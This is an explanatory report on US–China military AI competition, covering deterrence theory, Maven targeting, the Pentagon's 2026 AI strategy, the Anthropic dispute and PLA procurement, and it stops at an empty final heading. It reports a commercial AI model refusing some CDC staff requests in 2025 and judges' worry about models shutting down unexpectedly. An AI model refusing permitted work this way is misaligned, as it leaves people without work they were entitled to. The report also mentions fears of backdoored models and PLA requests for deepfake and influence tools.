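# US–China Military AI Competition and the Return of Deterrence Logic in the 2020s

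## What do deterrence, strategic stability and arms race mean?

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces. The Pentagon (the US defence department) and the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) want machine-learning software, usually called military AI, that finds targets, advises commanders, steers drones and attacks computer networks. Each side plans largely with the other in mind and most often prepares for a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms.

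People who study this competition mostly describe it in terms that American strategists developed for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Much of the disagreement about military AI is about whether those terms still apply.

### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

To deter an opponent is to convince it that an action would bring it more harm than gain. The side making the threat must be able to carry it out, and the opponent must believe that it would and understand what the threat covers. The American economist Thomas Schelling spent much of his career studying the difference between having force and deterring with it. In *The Art of Commitment*, he wrote that fighting abroad is a military act, but persuading others that one would fight abroad, at great risk, takes more than an army. A state must have that intention, which it sometimes has to form deliberately, and must communicate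 it to others.

That last step is harder with software. A satellite can photograph an aircraft carrier but not a better targeting algorithm. A government that reveals how it can break into an enemy's network will probably lose that access, because the enemy will fix the vulnerability.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, Taiwan and the United States could deter an invasion this way if they could fill the Taiwan Strait with enough mines, missiles and cheap drones to sink an invasion fleet, and Chinese commanders knew it. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens retaliation that would hurt the attacker, such as a US warning that an invasion would cut China off from dollar banking. The cutoff would not stop the landing craft, but it might do China more harm than taking Taiwan is worth. Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that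 the power to hurt, unlike brute force, works best when held in reserve.

Strategists have generally trusted denial more than punishment. Forces already in place are more credible than a threat to hurt an attacker later, particularly if carrying out the threat would also hurt the defender. Such threats are even less credible when they protect a third party such as Taiwan, which has no treaty obliging the United States to fight for it. Denial can deter an attack even if the defender isn't certain to win. American troops in Cold War Europe could not have held off a full Soviet offensive, but they had considerable deterrent value because they ruled out a quick and easy one.

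### Second-strike capability and mutual vulnerability

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of deterrence by punishment. In the 1950s, American analysts realized that a well-aimed surprise attack might destroy an opponent's bombers and missiles before they left the ground. A country with a large but exposed arsenal could therefore be in more danger than one with a small, well-hidden arsenal. The remedy was second-strike capability, the ability to survive a first attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Countries came to rely mainly on missile submarines for this because they are very hard to find.

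The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* why this arrangement might keep the peace. Neither superpower could defend its cities against nuclear missiles, but neither could gain by attacking, because the attacker would be destroyed in turn, so neither had a reason to fire first in a crisis. Both could have this protection at once, and it was cheap. When Jervis wrote, deterring a direct attack on the United States took less than one per cent of national product. If one side spent heavily on a disarming first strike, the other could cancel the effort by spending far less on protecting its own forces.

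Jervis counterintuitively counted city defences as offensive weapons, because a state that could shield its own people could attack others without suffering retaliation. That reasoning helped to produce the superpowers' 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The evidence that mutual vulnerability kept the Cold War peace is weaker than the logic, however, because an absence of attacks can have many causes besides deterrence.

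In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined sufficient retaliation as killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. His analysts estimated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads, but they left out the effects of fire. Glaser and Fetter (2016) cite later estimates that include fire, in which 70 such warheads would kill a fifth of the Soviet population and only 40 would kill a fifth of the American population. When they wrote, China had about 45 missiles able to reach US cities, with destructive power equal to between 45 and 90 one-megaton warheads. By McNamara's standard, the United States would have had to eliminate about half of that force to escape assured destruction, and Glaser and Fetter thought it comfortably could. China has since built many more missiles, so these calculations are out of date.

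Glaser and Fetter's recommendation has held up better. They advised Washington to give up damage limitation against China, meaning the attempt to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they land, by striking them at home and intercepting the rest. They argued that it would add little to deterrence, since American and allied conventional forces could already deter a large Chinese attack, and that it would frighten Beijing into hasty decisions. In a published reply, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argued that damage limitation was far more feasible than Glaser and Fetter allowed and could contribute a great deal to US strategy. The two sides disagreed partly over whether American sensors could keep track of missiles on trucks, a task for which better AI might matter.

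### Two kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms in peacetime. Either part of this definition can hold without the other.

Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked how two sides that both prefer peace might still go to war. Each sees a small chance that the other will attack, and so has a small reason to attack first. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which makes an attack seem more likely and strengthens the reason to go first. This can happen even if neither side is foolish or aggressive. The advantage of striking first drives the spiral, and secure second-strike forces remove most of that advantage.

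Arms-race stability concerns the build-up of weapons in peacetime. Jervis reduced it to whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset a dollar its rival spends on offence. Suppose one side adds 100 units of weapons and its rival can restore its own safety by adding 50. The first side then adds 25, the rival about 12, and the build-up levels off at a combined total of 200 units. If each response must instead be half as large again as the last, the additions run 100, 150, 225 and keep growing until one side runs out of money or backs down.

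A measure that improves one kind of stability may do nothing for the other, or may weaken it. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling observed that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual disarmament view that fewer missiles are safer. In a hypothetical case, each side needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate convincingly, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If a treaty allows each side 120 missiles, a surprise attack leaves the victim with about 60, too few to deter. If it allows 400, about 200 survive, so the higher limit is safer in a crisis.

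Glaser and Fetter argue that damage limitation fails both tests. China has to keep building to protect its deterrent, and the United States has to keep building to threaten it. In a crisis, both sides feel pressure to act early, China because it may lose its missiles and the United States because it wants to hit them before they launch. Schelling concluded from problems of this sort, in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attack was a way of improving one's own military position rather than renouncing it.

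### The security dilemma and the arms race

Jervis's article is also the standard source for the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. His example was the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size would threaten any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade, almost regardless of Britain's intentions.

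In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether offensive forces look different from defensive ones. Together, these two conditions give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous world: arming for safety looks like arming for conquest, and striking first pays | A milder dilemma, in which both sides can often be secure |
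| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; a build-up gives warning | The safest world |

Military AI probably belongs in the upper row, where offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart. Taiwan might use drones to sink an invasion fleet, but China could use the same kind of drones to protect one. Jervis met the same difficulty with anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, although Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. It is much less clear whether AI favours the attacker or the defender, and people who are sure of either are usually thinking of one particular weapon.

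An arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rivals, in which each one's build-up drives the others'. It is one possible response to a security dilemma, but states may instead show restraint or find that modest defences suffice. A race can also occur without a dilemma, since two governments that both want conquest can race without misreading each other.

*Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) points out that the usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it. A state that arms because it feels insecure calls for more care, because a stronger deterrent may make it feel even less secure. Americans who disagree about China often disagree about which kind of state it is. On AI in particular, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argued that "security dilemma" was a better description than "arms race," largely because military spending on AI was then too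 small to count as a race.

### What "return" means

The United States continued to practice deterrence after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, keeping its nuclear arsenal and its promises to defend allies. But deterrence became less prominent in American planning, as war between great powers seemed remote and terrorism, insurgencies and small hostile states took up more of the attention. Russian attacks on Ukraine and China's growing strength turned attention back to deterring war between great powers.

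The Pentagon's 2022 National Defense Strategy made "integrated deterrence" its central idea. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, describe it as the belief that military forces, other instruments of state power and allies can deter more together than any of them can separately. Mazarr, Langeland and colleagues (2024), in *The Space Enterprise and Integrated Deterrence*, present the strategy as a response to the "growing centrality of deterrence". In its 2022 nuclear review, the US government expected that by 2030 the country would for the first time face two major nuclear powers, Russia and China, as potential adversaries.

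Beijing also uses the word "deterrence". Xi Jinping's report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022 called for a strong system of strategic deterrence. Chinese specialists had already been raising the subject for years, and Glaser and Fetter quote their irritation that Washington would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability with China. The return of deterrence logic is therefore a change in emphasis and in whom planners aim to deter.

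### Why AI is hard to fit into the scheme

Critics of the nuclear analogy, including Scharre and the policy writers Klyman and Piliero, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow kind of device. Others add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes too fast for negotiations to keep up.

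Defenders of the nuclear analogy tend to claim less for it than its critics suppose. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many uses of the analogy do not depend on close resemblance. It supplies a vocabulary, and working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive. Some authors go further and adapt mutual assured destruction into a proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", with sabotage in place of missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, concede the differences but value the nuclear case because no other shows hostile superpowers building checks on each other for so long and with so much at stake. That seems a fair reason to study nuclear history, though it does not show that the same checks would work on software.

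The analogy to nuclear weapons is weakest when it comes to counting. Glaser and Fetter could start with 45 missiles and work out what those missiles would do, but AI has no equivalent unit to count. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a technology that improves many other things but is not itself a weapon. A military can copy one program onto ten drones or ten thousand, and an update can alter what all of them do without any change to the hardware. Civilian firms also use much of the same hardware and talent. A rival therefore has to estimate what it faces, and cautious planners will choose high estimates.

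The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace divides the work into "sense, make sense, act", and three of the main uses of military AI follow that order. In sensing and intelligence, software searches satellite images, radar returns and intercepted messages for things a human analyst should examine, such as a ship that has left port or a missile launcher under trees. This use is the most directly relevant to second-strike capability, which depends on forces staying hidden.

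Decision support systems gather data and propose assessments, targets or plans to a human commander. They mainly affect crisis stability, because the commander may have very little time to question their proposals. Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets without further human control once someone has launched them. Cheap drones with this ability are attractive for denial because a defender can accept losing large numbers of them, and jamming the link to an operator no longer stops them.

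Cyber operations, the fourth use, overlap with the other three. AI can search software for flaws and help write code to exploit them, or it can find and repair them before an attacker does. Targets may include power grids, as well as the sensors and command networks that an enemy's other AI systems depend on. The threat of punishment is a poor deterrent to cyberattacks because the victim may not know who attacked it.

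## What military AI is the United States building and using?

The United States has gone furthest with software that finds targets and advises commanders, and its forces relied on such software in the 2026 war with Iran. Its plans for large numbers of cheap autonomous drones have moved more slowly. The Pentagon buys most of the technology in both areas from private companies. It has been in court with one of them, Anthropic, since March 2026 over who decides how the military may use AI.

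### From the Third Offset to DAWG

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced an effort that officials soon called the Third Offset strategy. An offset makes up for an opponent's numbers with better technology. The United States had done this with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had accurate long-range missiles of their own, and China's could reach the bases and aircraft carriers that American forces would use to defend Taiwan. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put most of his hopes in AI and autonomy, and especially in teams of people and machines.

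Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 for a narrower purpose, to train software to pick out vehicles and people in drone video. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The immediate enemy was Islamic State, but Work also justified the project as a way to stay ahead of increasingly capable competitors. Google worked on Maven at first, but after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, it decided not to renew its contract, which ran out in March 2019. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, later became the main contractor.

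Deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme in August 2023 as an explicit response to China. She argued that China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. To counter it, the United States would field within 18 to 24 months several thousand drones cheap enough to lose.

When that period ended in August 2025, the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones rather than thousands, according to press reports. Officials kept much of the programme secret, so outsiders can't give an exact count. Some of the chosen models were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build in quantity. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control different manufacturers' drones together. Officials replied that Replicator had greatly shortened a buying process that often takes a decade.

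In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command. DAWG is meant to develop and test autonomous weapons as well as buy them quickly, and the administration has requested far more money for it than Replicator ever had. DAWG also inherited the problem of control software, and in January 2026 it helped launch a contest, with prizes of up to $100 million, for software that would let a commander direct a group of drones in plain language.

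### How Maven finds a target

Maven has grown from a video-sorting tool into Maven Smart System, which American commands around the world use. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, describes it as a platform that analyses and fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. Commanders also use it for much of what follows detection. Suppose a US command wants to find and destroy a missile launcher parked under trees. The work runs roughly like this:

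1. Satellites, drones, radars and listening posts send in images, radar returns and intercepted signals. Maven displays them on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces.
2. An image-recognition model, which engineers have trained on many labelled pictures, marks anything that resembles a launcher and gives each detection a confidence score.
3. The software compares the detection with the other feeds. If a radio signal typical of launcher crews came from the same spot a few minutes earlier, the system joins the two into one record, which deserves more trust than either alone.
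4. An analyst checks the record and nominates the launcher as a target, with coordinates and a priority. Staff compare it with lists of places that US forces may not strike, such as hospitals.
5. An officer with authority to order the strike approves or rejects it, often after taking a lawyer's advice.
6. The software compares the aircraft, missiles and artillery within reach and recommends one. An officer accepts or changes the recommendation and sends the order to a unit.

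Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, became part of this process later. They summarize intelligence reports and answer questions about them, so they matter more for choosing and ranking targets than for spotting objects in images.

People make the decisions in the last three steps, but the software influences which targets they see. If the model misses a launcher in the second step, no officer will consider it. If it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, someone has to notice the error, which is harder when hundreds of targets are waiting.

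Public evidence on Maven's performance is thin and fairly old. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven could match the output of the targeting staff of more than 2,000 employed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her comparison measured efficiency but not mistakes. Bloomberg journalists reported that year that human analysts correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in snow. The models have probably improved a good deal since then.

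### What the rules require of humans

The main Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, so it allows weapons that select their own targets after launch. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

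Maven largely falls outside these rules because it is a decision support system and does not fire weapons itself. An officer approves its targets because ordinary targeting procedures and the laws of war call for a responsible commander.

The directive's current text dates from January 2023, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon still cited that version in February 2026. Because the directive is departmental policy rather than law, a defence secretary can rewrite it but must notify Congress.

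### The January 2026 strategy

The current defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has made speed his main demand. He set it out on 9 January 2026 in a six-page memorandum, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". Hegseth called military AI a race throughout, and once an "AI arms race", but named neither China nor any other opponent. He ordered seven "pace-setting projects":

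| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have elite combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up simulations of combat against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years |
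| Project Grant | Use AI to make deterrence more dynamic |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Build AI agents for administrative work |

Each project has one leader, who must show progress to the deputy secretary every month. Hegseth set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said in remarks included in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The CDAO was to measure how quickly each project put AI into use.

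Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI model does what people intend. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, that power could extend to parts of Directive 3000.09.

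He also wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The rule is reasonable in that a year-old model may be much less capable than the latest one, but it leaves less than a month to test each new model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Anthropic dispute, a developer can't patch a language model like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model's security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

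Officials who buy AI must also comply with the 2026 defence authorization act. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Sean Courtney, a navy engineering officer, contrasts the act with the 30-day rule and points out that Congress made the act's provisions binding while Hegseth was demanding wartime speed.

Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI". In 2020 the Pentagon had adopted principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable meant partly that people could switch off a system that behaved unexpectedly. In a section of his memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth objected to models with ideological "tuning" and to suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. He did not repeal the 2020 principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

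He also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. This limit is fairly loose, because no US law bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon itself writes many of the rules that restrict them.

Ordinary office use still lagged behind these ambitions in September 2026. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said staff could no longer submit work without first running it through AI. Another said 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to email or let that official build agents. These are two anonymous opinions, but they suggest that the Pentagon found it easier to buy models than to integrate them into its networks.

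### AI in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the largest test of these tools. Official statements about their use are short. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said AI was helping his staff sift huge amounts of data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to strike. He did not say which systems his staff were using.

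The *Washington Post* reported that Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude, running together, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Pentagon has not published how many of those suggestions officers accepted or rejected.

US forces said they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the approvals equally, each would have had around 14 minutes per target. The actual time was probably longer, since planners had prepared many targets before the war. Even so, commanders working at this pace have to accept much of what they are told without checking it.

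On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials counted more than 150 dead, many of them children. The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated target data from when the building belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The early reports did not establish whether AI was involved. Old data can cause the same mistake without AI, but faster targeting leaves staff less time to check the data.

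On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks for lawful operational uses. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic, whose model had been in use when the war began, was not among them. In January, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) had already described plans to put xAI's model Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

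### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

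In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to.

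The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a say in lawful operations. *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the request "common-sense" and said that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it ever needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander in the middle of a battle would be unlikely to want to depend on such a call.

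Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its services without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still running on military systems.

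In early March Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during an active operation.

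The case split into two because of the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. She also found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on contract language, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation Michael mentioned.

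Supporters of the Pentagon thought Lin had missed the main point. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military must be sure a critical supplier will not keep control over lawful uses.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the second law, by two votes to one. The majority held that Hegseth could reasonably treat Anthropic's restrictions as a risk to operations and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

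Katsas's worry applies even without sabotage, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task. This happened in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude refused some staff requests until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. The military uses a different version and can test it for refusals before deployment, which answers much of the worry, though testers can't try every situation that might come up in a war.

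Both rulings can stand because they apply to different orders. Lin struck down the designation under the first law and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The appeals court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Vincent reported on 21 October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, when Clearinghouse last updated *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive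 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

### How far the Pentagon depends on private companies

Michael admitted in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and called this a mistake regardless of the quarrel. Replacing the model took a little over half a year. The March order allowed 180 days, until early September. On 10 September Michael said about 90 per cent of the work had moved, and everything on Maven had moved months earlier. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

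Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless, because Michael had led the failed talks and Palantir sells Maven. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, but he gave no test results. Still, the change suggests that the Pentagon can replace any single supplier fairly quickly as long as others offer similar models.

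The Pentagon would be in a much weaker position if all the leading companies insisted on the same limits. Hegseth told Amodei that no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns. But some OpenAI and Google employees do share them, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

The companies' leverage over the military comes mainly from their control of the next model. The Pentagon could have kept using its copy of Claude for years, because Anthropic could not switch it off, but that copy would have fallen further behind newer models. Hegseth's 30-day rule increases this dependence because the military now expects a steady supply of models that only a few companies can build. Earlier suppliers of tanks and aircraft also had few competitors, but most had no comparable civilian market to turn to if they lost the Pentagon's business.

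The government's treatment of Anthropic's next model, Mythos, shows how hard it is to avoid a leading developer. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon had declared the company a risk, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model. News reports that month said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. In September, after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as not entirely united on Anthropic.

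Changing suppliers also did little to reduce the unpredictability that the Pentagon's lawyers had stressed, because the replacement models have the same problems that judges raised about Claude at the hearing in May. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

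## What military AI is China building and using?

China is working on most of the same kinds of military AI as the United States, but outsiders know much less about how well its systems work. The PLA has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so none of its AI has faced a test like Maven's in the war with Iran. The public evidence comes mainly from PLA procurement requests, patents, research papers and a parade. It points to wide experimentation and, since early 2025, a rush to adopt Chinese language models, but it seldom shows which tools have reached fighting units.

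### From mechanization to intelligentization

Chinese military writers divide the PLA's modernization into three stages. Mechanization meant giving an army of foot soldiers tanks, aircraft and ships. Informatization meant connecting those machines to sensors, satellites and data links, so that a ship could fire at a target that only a distant aircraft could detect. Intelligentization means rebuilding the forces around AI, which would analyze that data and speed up commanders' decisions.

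The PLA's stages of modernization overlap. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and also urged it to speed up intelligentization. The goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary, is to advance all three together. Some units may therefore have to adopt AI before they have reliable networks to supply it with data.

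Chinese strategists see the third stage as a chance to catch up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors (Bresnick, 2024, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*). China would need decades to match American experience with submarines and aircraft carriers, but AI is new to everyone. As of 2024, though, the PLA had published no official account of how an intelligentized war would work.

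### How AI would find a weak point

The PLA's leading theory of how to win is called system destruction warfare. It treats an enemy force as a system whose parts depend on each other. The PLA would therefore try to paralyse the system by striking critical nodes, such as sensors, communications networks and command posts, instead of destroying ships and aircraft one by one.

The Department of Defense's newest annual report to Congress on the PLA, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), calls multi-domain precision warfare the PLA's "core operational concept". Under this concept, Chinese forces would link their sensors and command networks on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. AI would search the combined data for weak points in the American force, and commanders would attack those points with whatever weapons could reach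 them.

Suppose six American destroyers east of Taiwan are shooting down Chinese missiles. A destroyer's own radar can't detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 30 kilometres away, which leaves the crew about two minutes. The ships therefore rely on a radar aircraft that can see much farther and sends them its data. Chinese satellites, coastal radars and listening posts record which ships and aircraft are transmitting, where and when. Software compares these records, finds that all six ships turn up their own radars whenever the aircraft leaves to refuel, and infers that they depend on it. It then finds that the aircraft can stay up only because one tanker repeatedly refuels it at the same place.

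The tanker is the weak node, so the software compares ways of removing it, such as a long-range missile or a cyberattack on the fuel system at its home base, and a Chinese commander picks one. If the six radars turn on again an hour later and stay on, the attack has probably worked, and the PLA can launch its missiles at ships that have only two minutes' warning. This first step took one or two missiles, while sinking six alert destroyers might have taken dozens.

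Much of this is ordinary military reasoning that a good staff could do by hand, given enough time. AI would help by finding the pattern among thousands of ships, aircraft and signals while it still holds. The inference can be wrong, for example if a second radar aircraft is nearby but not transmitting. An opponent who knows how the PLA looks for patterns can also stage false ones.

The Department of Defense expects China's first cyberattacks in a war to hit American command networks, sensors and logistics, along with some civilian targets. Chinese hackers have already broken into US infrastructure in a campaign that American officials call Volt Typhoon. This preparation fits the theory, although it does not depend on AI.

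### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Chinese military units often buy products by publishing a request for proposals, which describes what they want and invites companies to bid. In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to find these requests in a larger collection of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests into English. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text.

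PLA units wanted decision support systems for every level of command. At the top, these would gather news, social media posts and business data, map major events and predict how political tension or unrest would develop. Lower down, they would help with targeting. Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few were for checking the damage afterwards. The requests often involved ships, submarines and satellites, because the PLA wants to offset American strengths at sea and in space.

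One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Nobody can fly 80 drones by hand, so the drones would have to mostly fly themselves while software divided the tasks among them. The Pentagon sought similar software through a prize contest in January 2026, at least a year after the Chinese request. The earlier request doesn't put China ahead, since getting such software to work is much harder than asking for it, as Replicator showed.

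The PLA treats people's perceptions and beliefs as a separate domain of war, which it calls the cognitive domain. One PLA unit requested an "intelligent deepfake system", software that fakes video and audio of people. It would collect material in at least ten languages into a searchable library, swap faces from the library into videos, and generate artificial scenes with sound. Another unit wanted a language model to analyze people's online activity and identify ways to influence them. A third wanted a simulator of how a message spreads through a social network.

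Some of the PLA's targets are domestic. It requested portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Some of the surveillance software was probably for watching its own soldiers, including a tool that would search a phone's payment records for signs of gambling. The PLA also evidently expects others to use deepfakes against it, because one unit asked for four detection models and three datasets to test them on.

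Many requests gave the winner only three to six months to deliver, and most were for fairly small sums. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widly and does not expect every project to succeed. A company could adapt an existing image-recognition program in that time, but it could hardly develop and properly test a new one. Many units also barred companies less than three years old, which excluded some of the most inventive ones. They made exceptions, since some asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023.

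A request shows that a unit wanted something and probably did not have it yet. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which requests led to a working product. They had no classified documents, which presumably cover the most important projects, and they found no requests for major weapons. They also chose not to count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so deepfakes might account for one request in fifty or one in two thousand. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite them individually, so others can't easily check their interpretations.

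### Who sells AI to the PLA

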